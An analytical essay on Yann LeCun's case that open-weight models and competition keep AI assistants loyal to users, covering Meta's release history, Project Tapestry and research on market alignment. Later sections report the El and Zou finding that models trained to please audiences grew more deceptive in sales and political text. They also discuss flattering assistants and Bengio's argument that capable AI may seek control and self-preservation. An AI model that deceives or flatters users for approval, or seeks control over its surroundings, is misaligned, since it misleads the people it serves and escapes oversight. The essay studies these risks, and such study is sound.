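# Yann LeCun and the case that open models and competition keep AI aligned to its users

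## LeCun's claim and Meta's policy of releasing model weights

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of the view that open models and competition keep AI aligned to its users. Supporters of this view hold that many freely downloadable AI systems, from many developers, protect the public better than a few closely guarded ones. They expect this to guard against companies or states that might gain too much power through AI, and against dangerous AI itself. LeCun helped to develop convolutional neural networks, for years the dominant method of image recognition, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2013 he founded the AI research laboratory of Meta (then Facebook). He became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018 and left in November 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs.

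During those years Meta released the weights of its Llama models for free, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made much the same case as LeCun. The argument depends on someone supplying open models, so Meta's record is a good test of it.

### Terms

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts the model to a task, a language or a set of values. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer has not published the training data and code. Advocates usually call such models open-source AI, but strict definitions also require open code, information about the training data, and freedom to use the model for any purpose. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama does not meet the definition kept by the Open Source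 Initiative, which sets criteria for open-source software.

Outsiders can use a proprietary model only as a service. They send requests to the owner's computers, often through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), and the owner can change the model, the price or the rules at any time.

An assistant is aligned to its users when it acts on what they want and would endorse, rather than on the aims of its provider or of the model itself. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and his critics arises because he worries mostly about providers, while many of them worry mostly about the models.

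### The argument in four steps

1. AI assistants will mediate most of the information people receive.
2. If a few companies or states own those assistants, they will hold dangerous power over opinion and culture.
3. Open models prevent this, because anyone can build a rival assistant on them.
4. Openness, and the competition it allows, also makes AI safer.

The claim about mediation is a forecast, though LeCun thinks it has partly come true. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech at UN Open Source Week in which he returned to it. LeCun said that people already ask an assistant instead of going to the primary source, and that they will soon wear smart glasses that let an assistant see and hear whatever they do. He sees a danger to languages, value systems, political opinion and democracy if all of this runs through proprietary systems from a handful of American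 and Chinese companies.

In LeCun's view "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system", so a society with very few assistants gets very few sets of biases, even if the assistants' owners mean no harm. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, takes a darker view, warning that the owner of a secret model that mediates all information can "shape what people believe, how people act" and censor at will.

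Open models are supposed to let people use an assistant without depending on its owner. LeCun told the UN audience that most countries lack the money or talent to train a good large language model. Far more of them could fine-tune an existing one. People could then choose among assistants much as they choose among newspapers.

Advocates of open models cite more than one mechanism for safety. LeCun has stressed testing by outsiders, who find flaws that the developer missed. He has also relied on market forces, which ought to punish the sellers of bad products. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. That is a much stronger claim than the one about testing. Somebody can fix a flaw that outsiders find, but a balance of power has to hold when somebody deliberately uses a capable model to do harm.

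In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, given to the US Senate intelligence committee on 19 September 2023, LeCun (2023) named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI and offered open sharing as a way to start on both. He argued that it would give researchers and businesses tools they could not build themselves, and that a wide community would find and fix weaknesses in public. He also conceded, "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced," and said that proprietary models had their place too. He gave no rule for deciding which models should stay closed, and much of the later dispute is about what that rule should be.

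The testimony also fits awkwardly with the talk of many competing models. LeCun told the senators that an open model would become an industry standard, and he counted it a gain that dozens of companies would no longer each build their own. He wanted many adaptations of a shared model. The competing assistants would then share one base model or a few, and a bias in a shared base could reach every assistant built on it unless the people fine-tuning it noticed and corrected it.

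Six weeks later, LeCun was blunter. In a post on 29 October 2023, quoted by Futurism, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He wrote that they were attempting regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules that would shut out their competitors, and that scientists who warned of doom were giving them ammunition. He said it would be a catastrophe if a small number of companies controlled AI. DailyAI quoted his warning that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would "control people's entire digital diet". According to the account of the post in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he relied on democracy, market forces and the regulation of products, but opposed regulating research and development.

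Other organisations shared LeCun's support for open models. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing them, has long argued for openness. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement in autumn 2023 that presented openness as a means to safety, and LeCun signed it. In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a body that promotes open-source AI. Some allies dislike Meta intensely. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) called Zuckerberg's August essay self-serving but agreed with him that open-source AI is vital to preventing a future in which "oligarchs control everything".

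### Who pays for open models

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights gives rivals the result for free. Zuckerberg explained why Meta would do so in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", much of which is about business.

Mark Zuckerberg's experience with Apple was a "major reason" for his push towards open AI, Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*. Meta reaches a large share of its users through iPhones, where Apple decides what an app may do. If everyone built on a rival's closed model, Meta would again be subject to another company's rules.

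Zuckerberg also expected an ecosystem to form around Meta's open models. When outsiders write tools for a company's model and tune it to new chips, the company benefits from work it did not pay for. For example, when Meta released a small open model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced support for it in several software libraries the same day.

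The third business reason was that releasing the weights cost Meta little, because Meta made its money from advertising and not, like OpenAI and similar companies, from selling access to models. "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue," Zuckerberg said. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes this passage alongside his later statements.

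*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reports that doubters thought Meta had come late to the field and wanted to disrupt it with a powerful free model. This is consistent with the letter, because a company that trails loses little by giving its model away and lowers the price that the leaders can charge. But both accounts imply that Meta would be less willing to give its models away if it caught up or began to sell models itself.

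### The Linux precedent

Zuckerberg and LeCun both argued from the history of Linux, the free operating system. Large technology companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system. Linux began as the weaker product, improved because so many people could modify it, and now runs most cloud computing and most phones. LeCun told the UN audience the same story from the buyer's side. In the late 1990s, he said, anyone who wanted to start a website bought proprietary machines from firms such as Sun Microsystems, running proprietary software. A few years later, commodity hardware and open-source software had wiped out that business.

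LeCun had also used the precedent at the Senate hearing, when the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, pressed him on guardrails. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the exchange. Warner said the promise to democratise access reminded him of social media companies, which had also planned to add guardrails later and never did. LeCun answered that AI models are basic infrastructure, of little use until customised, and that open platforms had won on the internet because they were safer and easier to adapt.

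Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified alongside LeCun, partly agreed. He thought openness made sense for something like the protocols that govern internet addresses, but he was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific powerful models, which may not be infrastructure in that sense. OpenAI's API let researchers work with the model while the company kept the ability to set and enforce rules on its use, which nobody can do once the weights are released.

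The analogy with Linux is weaker when it comes to money. Programmers improve Linux in small pieces, and each piece stays in the system for the next person. A model's weights come from an enormous training run on one owner's machines. People who fine-tune a copy make it better for their purpose, but they do not produce the next base model, which somebody has to pay to train from scratch. Meta trained its best models of 2026 in a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). LeCun's current project, Tapestry, would have many countries and institutions train a shared model, which is at least an attempt to address who pays.

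### From Llama to Muse

According to GZERO Media, LeCun proposed opening the first LLaMA, but Meta's lawyers warned that this might bring more trouble with regulators. Meta compromised by giving the weights to researchers case by case and prohibiting commercial use. Somebody then leaked the weights on 4chan, and as VentureBeat pointed out, it was the leak that gave developers everywhere access to a capable language model.

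In 2023, Meta's leadership argued every week over whether to release Llama 2, according to LeCun's account at the 2026 VivaTech conference, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed hard for openness until Zuckerberg decided in a meeting: "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." The policy that LeCun's public argument relied on therefore depended on Zuckerberg's decision alone.

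Meta's openness also had conditions. The Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek Meta's permission, which excluded hardly anyone except its largest rivals, and bound everyone else to an acceptable use policy. These terms mattered little to a start-up or a university, but they show that Meta had its competitors in mind.

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025 and most developers to start using mainly open models. Both forecasts can now be checked against events.

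The prediction about Llama failed. After Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, critics alleged that its training data had included answers to the benchmarks used to score it, according to *Life After Llama*. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI. It also made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and rebuilt its laboratories. Griffin and Wagner (2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". By August 2026, Meta seemed set to retire the Llama family, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*.

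The prediction about developers is harder to judge. Nathan Lambert, who writes on open models, says demand for them was accelerating in 2026 and many businesses wanted to own the model they depend on. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) also says that until October 2026 the best American open models had been largely irrelevant to customers who needed the strongest performance. Growing demand falls well short of the shift that Zuckerberg announced.

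Zuckerberg's own commitment had loosened by then. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had said on a podcast a year earlier that a large enough jump in capability might make release unsafe, so this was not a complete reversal. Quartz, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama.

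LeCun left that November. According to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, a rift with Zuckerberg had been growing, and LeCun thought the company had retreated to ideas that were "essentially safe and proved". At VivaTech he said that a new group had pulled his old laboratory into working on its short-term goals and that there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He denied any bitterness. He kept making the same argument for openness after he left, which is decent evidence that he had not been making it on Meta's behalf.

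A month after LeCun's departure, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was steering the company towards a paid model. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 but withheld its weights. At first most outsiders could use it only through Meta's own products, though selected partners had access to a private preview, and Fortune (2026) judged it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. The company said it hoped to open later versions. Meta then began to sell API access cheaply, although one of its vice presidents, Manohar Paluri, had in December 2024 called it ridiculous to imagine a world with "an API for intelligence". *Meta Sparks A Price War* observed that Meta can cover the costs of its models from advertising, and Zuckerberg complained about the "very high margins" of other laboratories.

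Meta partly returned to releasing weights in the summer of 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (weights) meant for laptops, under a standard permissive licence. In his essay, published the same day, Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones, and Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, Fortune (2026) reported.

Public weights followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone may download and that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training before release and reported that it met the thresholds in its own safety framework. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it offers only through its API and its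 coding product. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with the safety training added. Meta had already launched version 1.3 by then, so it released the weights of a good model but withheld those of at least two better ones.

The new licence is stricter in some respects than Llama's. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must follow an acceptable use policy. Companies that deploy the model need a separate agreement with Meta if their total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant cases. Still, the revenue limit reflects that Meta had sales to protect by 2026, whereas in 2024 Zuckerberg could say that release cost the company no sales.

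Zuckerberg attributed Meta's retreat in 2025 to safety, while news reports pointed to revenue. It is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right, and both may be. The events of 2026 fit revenue somewhat better. In August Zuckerberg dismissed the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a concentration of power can make it safe, and in October Meta put its best models behind a paid interface.

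### What remains if one firm changes its mind

While Meta hesitated, Chinese laboratories took the lead in open weights. Meta concedes this by including the word "US" in its own headline. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind GLM 5.3 from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, both released that summer. Excluding Meta's model and one from the American start-up Reflection, he counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one. LeCun had told the Senate in 2023 that by open-sourcing its tools the United States would improve its models faster than adversaries could build on them, but that did not happen, at least among open models.

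Meta's record shows the risk of relying on one firm's incentives to keep open models available as a safeguard. The reasons in the 2024 letter seem sincere, but they were those of a company that trailed its rivals and had no models to sell. Meta changed its policy when its circumstances changed, and developers who had built on Llama worried about what would come next. Meta cannot recall the weights it has released, so a Llama model on somebody's own server still works as well as it did before, but it falls further behind every year unless someone supplies a successor.

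LeCun replies that the supplier does not matter much. When the journalist Steven Levy remarked at VivaTech that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch for openness, he answered "Carrying the PyTorch", referring to Meta's free toolkit, which much of the industry uses to build models. In the UN speech he admitted that he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to back a worldwide open effort and that this "didn't quite fly". He still thinks it is "inevitable" that infrastructure becomes open, because there is demand for open platforms, which are cheaper and more secure and which people can run locally to keep their data private.

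The Chinese releases support him, and so does Meta's return to open weights six months after it launched Muse Spark closed. No single company's change of policy has stopped the supply of open models. But his reply explains only the demand for them. Buyers nearly always want products that are cheaper and easier to modify, but somebody still has to pay for the training. Lambert notes that other prominent suppliers of open models now also set revenue limits so that they can claim a share when others resell access, which suggests that they feel the same pressure as Meta. The likeliest long-term sponsors may be companies whose other products become more valuable when models are free. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel are among the participants LeCun lists for Tapestry.

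LeCun also conceded in that speech that "people will just use the best system that's around". If he is right, open models limit the power of those who own the best models only while the open ones are nearly as good. Meta, which he once persuaded to open its models, now keeps its best ones closed.

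## How diversity and choice are meant to keep assistants on the user's side

LeCun expects assistants to be loyal to their users partly because of variety, since people could pick an assistant that shares their language and outlook, and partly because of the market, since buyers would refuse AI that works against them. The availability of good open models would not ensure this loyalty by itself, and either mechanism could fail even if the other works.

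### No neutral assistant

Early in 2024, Google's Gemini drew a black George Washington and refused to describe the protests in Tiananmen Square. LeCun wrote on social media that open source was the answer, and the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him to explain. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he replied that nobody can build an unbiased assistant, however good the engineering, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". Rather than blame the politics of Google's engineers, he said that a company with a vast audience is cautious because it must avoid offending many people, and that some group will call its product biased however the company adjusts it.

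If he is right about that, competition between large companies will not produce much variety, because firms that sell one assistant to everybody have a reason to make it bland. Variety has to come from suppliers with smaller audiences, which is why LeCun relies so heavily on fine-tuning open models. He told Fridman that the founder of Infosys, an Indian software company, was funding a version of Llama 2 for all 22 of India's official languages. A former colleague was working on models in the local languages of Senegal, where doctors are scarce, so that people could get medical information.

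LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that we need diverse assistants "for the same reason we need a diverse press". Democracies rely on having many newspapers with different owners and opinions, not on any one newspaper being neutral. He also compared AI to Wikipedia, which no company on the American West Coast could have written alone. He argued that people around the world will help train a shared model only if it is open.

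The analogy with the press works well for the supply of competing sources, but less well for how people find out that they have been misled. A rival can quote and rebut a newspaper article because every reader gets the same one, whereas an assistant answers each person in private and may answer the next person differently. Open weights help a little, since a critic can run the same model and test it. People are also free to choose the assistant that flatters their existing opinions, so a society could have hundreds of assistants while most of its members each hear from only one.

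Another difficulty is who chooses the assistant, since LeCun often speaks of countries. He told Fridman that the French government would not accept three companies on the American West Coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet". *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica shared his view at the UN. But a government that tunes the assistant its citizens use has much the same power over them that LeCun fears in a company. Variety between countries protects citizens only if they can also use assistants that their own government did not tune.

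### Project Tapestry

Fine-tuning lets outsiders adapt a model after somebody else has decided what went into it. LeCun wants them to take part earlier. Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) announced in April with LeCun as chief science adviser, is an attempt to train a base model across many institutions that will not hand over their data. Its web page, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

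1. Each participant receives a copy of the shared model.
2. It trains that copy on its own data and its own computers, which changes the weights.
3. It sends the changed weights to a central core, while any sensitive data stays where it was.
4. The core merges the weights from all participants and sends back an improved model.
5. Participants repeat this, and each may then tune a version that it owns outright.

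LeCun calls the weights "parameter vectors", meaning long lists of numbers. In the UN speech that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun predicted that the resulting model would speak all the world's languages and understand all its value systems, "at least at the basic level".

The project published its first results on 1 September 2026, from sites in India, Australia and the United States. The sites trained models together without moving any training data. When they merged their weights half as often, with total training unchanged, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. That is awkward for a scheme meant to give poorer participants a say, though better scheduling may fix it.

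The finding about values matters more for LeCun's argument. Further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Someone who wants an assistant with a different outlook gains little if only its survey answers change. This is one early result, and the project made closing the gap a goal for the autumn, but the people who reported it would have liked to find the opposite.

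Tapestry is also far from replacing Meta or the Chinese laboratories as a supplier. According to its technical site, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, one working group is to choose an existing open-weight base model to start from. Under the roadmap, the project would train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempt a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, if it has the money and computing power.

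### "Nobody would buy it anyway"

In the same interview with TIME, LeCun dismissed the fear that AI systems would try to dominate people. He said that building such a drive into them would be stupid, and also useless: "Nobody would buy it anyway." The same reasoning applies to milder cases, such as an assistant that steers its user towards a sponsor's products, because the user can switch to another assistant.

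Switching assistants helps a user only if a better one is available, and every provider may have some interest that conflicts with the user's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a choice among several disloyal assistants is worth nearly as much to the user as a perfectly loyal one.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults several AI systems about treatments. Each system belongs to a drug company, and its goals are to help the patient recover and to get the doctor to prescribe that company's drug. No system is trustworthy alone, but each is biased toward a different company's drug. If every relevant company takes part, the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's.

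The formal condition generalises this. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome according to how much somebody wants it. Write u(a, y) for the user's score when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the score of provider i. The providers satisfy the condition, which Collina and colleagues call approximate market alignment, if there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

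|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within ε of the user's goal everywhere, though no single provider's goal has to be close. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull.

For example, take a user who cares equally about low price and quality, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Provider A gives price a weight of 0.8 and quality 0.2, while provider B gives price 0.2 and quality 0.8. Neither matches her, but an equal mix gives 0.5 and 0.5, so ε is zero. Now suppose both providers also earn money from the time she spends in the app, which she does not value.

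| | Low price | Quality | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Provider A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Provider B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Every mix of A and B keeps the 0.2 on time. The constant c can absorb half of the resulting error, which leaves ε at 0.1. Adding a third and a fourth provider with the same interest in her time would not reduce ε, but adding one that does not earn money from her attention could. Open models may help here, because a model she runs on her own computer does not have to serve advertisers' interests.

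In the version of the theorem closest to a real market, the user tries the assistants and then signs up with the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues show that in any equilibrium, meaning no provider can gain by changing only its own product, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, minus 2ε. In the app-time example, she might lose up to 0.2.

Suppose she ended up more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could win her over by offering that assistant, and in equilibrium none of them wants to, so each provider must like the present outcome at least as much. The present outcome must then score at least as well on every weighted average of their goals. But one of those averages is within ε of her own goal, so she cannot be more than 2ε worse off, which contradicts the assumption. The same bound holds when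 she consults all the assistants at once, provided that a perfectly aligned one could have told her the best action.

Each provider in this model cares about what the user ends up doing, whoever advises her, and wants to be chosen only so that it can steer her. Real companies also want her subscription or her attention. Wanting her subscription may make them more eager to please her, but wanting her attention may not.

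The model also assumes that the user knows how well each assistant would serve her, uses it optimally and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. It assumes, too, that providers commit to fixed behaviour before she chooses. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and note that commitment may become a worse assumption as assistants begin to remember and change over time. LeCun expects an assistant to become its user's "best digital friend". Someone who has had such an assistant for five years will find it harder to leave than the user in the theorem does.

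### Does the condition hold?

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of imperfect models match a person's preferences better than the best single model. In one test they gave an OpenAI model 100 variations of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer, and compared the scores with average human ratings. The best weighted mixture had about 71 percent less error than the best single variation. A simple average did worse than the best single variation, so the weights matter. In a similar test with 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted mixture reduced error by about 52 percent, although the same model with the original instruction stood in for the human. Mixtures of nine language models also usually matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one of the nine.

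These tests show that a good mixture exists but not that competition delivers it, so they support the theory's condition rather than the whole theory. To test the effect of competition, the authors simulated small markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem requires, and in most cases adding a second provider brought her a significant gain. These results give some support to the idea that a handful of competitors might be enough.

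The paper also gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. If every developer aims at the user's goal and misses at random, the errors cancel out when averaged. But with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, the paper's formula requires about 415 independently built models to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Fewer might be enough in practice, but if the models make similar errors, even thousands might not be.

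In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure, while answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

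*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) weakens this considerably. Two answers to the same request will resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured pairs of this kind and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs passed 0.8, the main threshold Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Nobody has yet compared the models with a matched group of humans, who might also repeat each other.

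However, the critics found little variety in some cases. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Time was among the least varied of their twelve topics, and this similarity is harmless. Shared political assumptions or blind spots would matter for LeCun's argument, but neither team set out to measure them. Still, their results suggest that the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of independent points of view.

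### What buyers reward

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how training models to win over an audience affects their behavior. They trained two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who compared two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the version most readers preferred, and in one variant also trained them to predict the readers' comments. A stronger model checked the texts for falsehoods and other harms.

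Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. With the training on comments, disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent in Qwen's social media posts but fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent in Llama's. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, and real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. One trained model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

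The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the bigger gain in sales raised deception by 5.7 percent. The abstract's election figures also mix results from two different models. The absolute changes are mostly small, and the readers were simulated, so they could not return the watch case as a real customer could. Even so, competition made the models both better at pleasing their audience and more deceptive, which is a problem for the argument that "nobody would buy it". Collina's user knows how well each assistant serves her, whereas these readers saw only the pitches and could not check them.

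Something similar could happen with flattery. A person may prefer an assistant that praises a bad business plan and only later wish that it had not. If alignment to users includes what they would endorse on reflection, this assistant is misaligned even though it has kept its customer. El and Zou did not test this, and how often it happens would have to be measured separately.

A simpler reading of their experiment is that the sales model served its user, the seller, and harmed the customers. Collina's theorem considers only the user and the providers, so an assistant that helped its user cheat other people could still satisfy it.

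David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in an online comment on one of LeCun's debates that safety from catastrophe is a common good, and so "companies should be expected to undersupply it". A buyer who pays extra for a safer model gets a small part of the benefit, and everyone else gets the rest for free. Economists make the same argument about pollution. Having more sellers to choose from does not solve this kind of problem, and the usual remedies are law and liability.

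LeCun does accept some regulation. In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he noted that AI for medical diagnosis or driving already has to pass tests before going on sale. Chatbots face no such rule, he said, because the risk of major harm from them is small. His confidence in the market depends on that judgment, so someone who thinks chatbots can seriously harm third parties has no reason to share his confidence.

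### Many assistants on one base

In that same conversation LeCun predicted one or two dominant open platforms "on top of which the entire industry would be built", with a few proprietary ones serving niches. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that an open model would become an industry standard, which he welcomed. Yet he also wants assistants to be as varied as newspapers.

LeCun reconciles a shared base model with diverse assistants by putting the variety in the layer above the base. Nearly all servers run Linux, yet the websites on them differ. But unlike an operating system, a base model has already been shaped by its training data in what it presents as normal or true, including on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

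How much the upper layer can change is still uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone reliably made models' answers more varied, and in Collina's experiment, changing only the instructions usefully varied the film ratings. Tapestry's trial used training, which changed survey answers but left behaviour about the same. Fine-tuning probably works well for adding a missing language or missing medical knowledge, where anyone who speaks the language or knows the medicine can check the result. There is little evidence so far on whether it works for values, and that evidence is somewhat discouraging.

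Users would be safer with several base models from developers who do not share data or methods, because comparing the models would reveal a slant in any one of them. Newspapers catch each other's mistakes in the same way. With only one or two open platforms, as LeCun predicts, there would be little to compare.

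## Whether good AI can hold bad AI in check: the Munk Debate and after

A choice of assistants can protect a user from one that is biased or disloyal, but it does much less to stop a person who picks a model to hurt others, or a model that nobody controls. LeCun argues that in both cases better AI will stop the bad AI. He defended this view in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate.

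### The debate and its vote

The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning that it might end human civilisation or damage it beyond recovery. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the MIT professor Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

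The Hub, a Canadian outlet, published interviews that all four debaters gave beforehand. LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making turbojets safe. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had built one yet, and he thought human-level AI was in the same position. He said it would not emerge by accident and that engineers would build weaker systems first, keep them in a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from the outside), and make them smarter step by step.

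He also denied that intelligent machines would want power. He said humans like to dominate because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which are not social, have no such desire. Engineers, he argued, would not build that desire into a machine. He also said the good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" than those who misuse AI, and would have more powerful systems. Social networks, he noted, already relied on AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

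Bengio said that once very powerful AI is easy to get, somebody will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to catastrophe, out of malice or by mistake. In answer to the orangutan example, he argued that a machine with almost any goal does better if it survives and controls its surroundings, so it may seek control even though nobody gave it a wish to dominate. LeCun's point about evolution does not address that argument. Tegmark shared both worries and added that AI might outcompete people. Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible route to disaster, but expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to contain the harm.

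One of LeCun's examples weakens his own case. To show that people give up technologies that prove dangerous, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which he said were abandoned because of radiation and the risk of proliferation. Those dangers are a reason to keep some technologies out of general circulation. LeCun seems to accept that principle but to think AI is not that kind of technology.

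Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers asked for votes by email instead. It is unknown how many people replied. An early count put support at 61 percent and a later one at 64. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

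The two counts differ by as much as the official swing, so the result may well be noise. On either count, a clear majority still saw a threat. It is also unclear what a vote against the motion meant. By von Wendt's account, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and expected engineers to keep it under control, whereas Mitchell did not think it was coming at all. A listener could also have voted either way while agreeing with both LeCun, who said there was no threat because people would solve the problem, and Bengio, who wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it.

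### "My good AI against your bad AI"

LeCun argued in a January 2024 TIME interview that good AI could hold bad AI in check. He said society could either keep AI secret and hope the bad guys never got it, or open it up so widely that progress was fast and the bad guys always trailed behind. He preferred openness: "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." If somebody deliberately built an AI that sought to dominate, he said, smarter and better AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with people who try the same.

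Zuckerberg gave a more specific version in his July 2024 letter, which TIME quoted at length. He expected outside scrutiny to deal with accidental harm. For deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors who had less. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems. He applied the same idea to AI itself, arguing that many agents with different owners and aims would keep each other in check.

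Good AI can hold bad AI in check only if it does what its defenders want. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system do that, defenders have no good AI to use against the bad one, and distributing more copies makes matters worse. LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to do it, but he told The Hub that he had only a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He called the chatbots of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that the type of model behind them would disappear within five years, by 2028. For now, the people defending computer systems rely on the same type of model.

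Zuckerberg argues that the market will keep agents aligned, because nobody will trust an agent that acts against them. If billions of people use personal agents and scrutinise them, he reasons, the industry must have solved alignment. This assumes that people can tell when an agent is acting against them. In El and Zou's experiment, audiences rewarded models that were becoming more deceptive.

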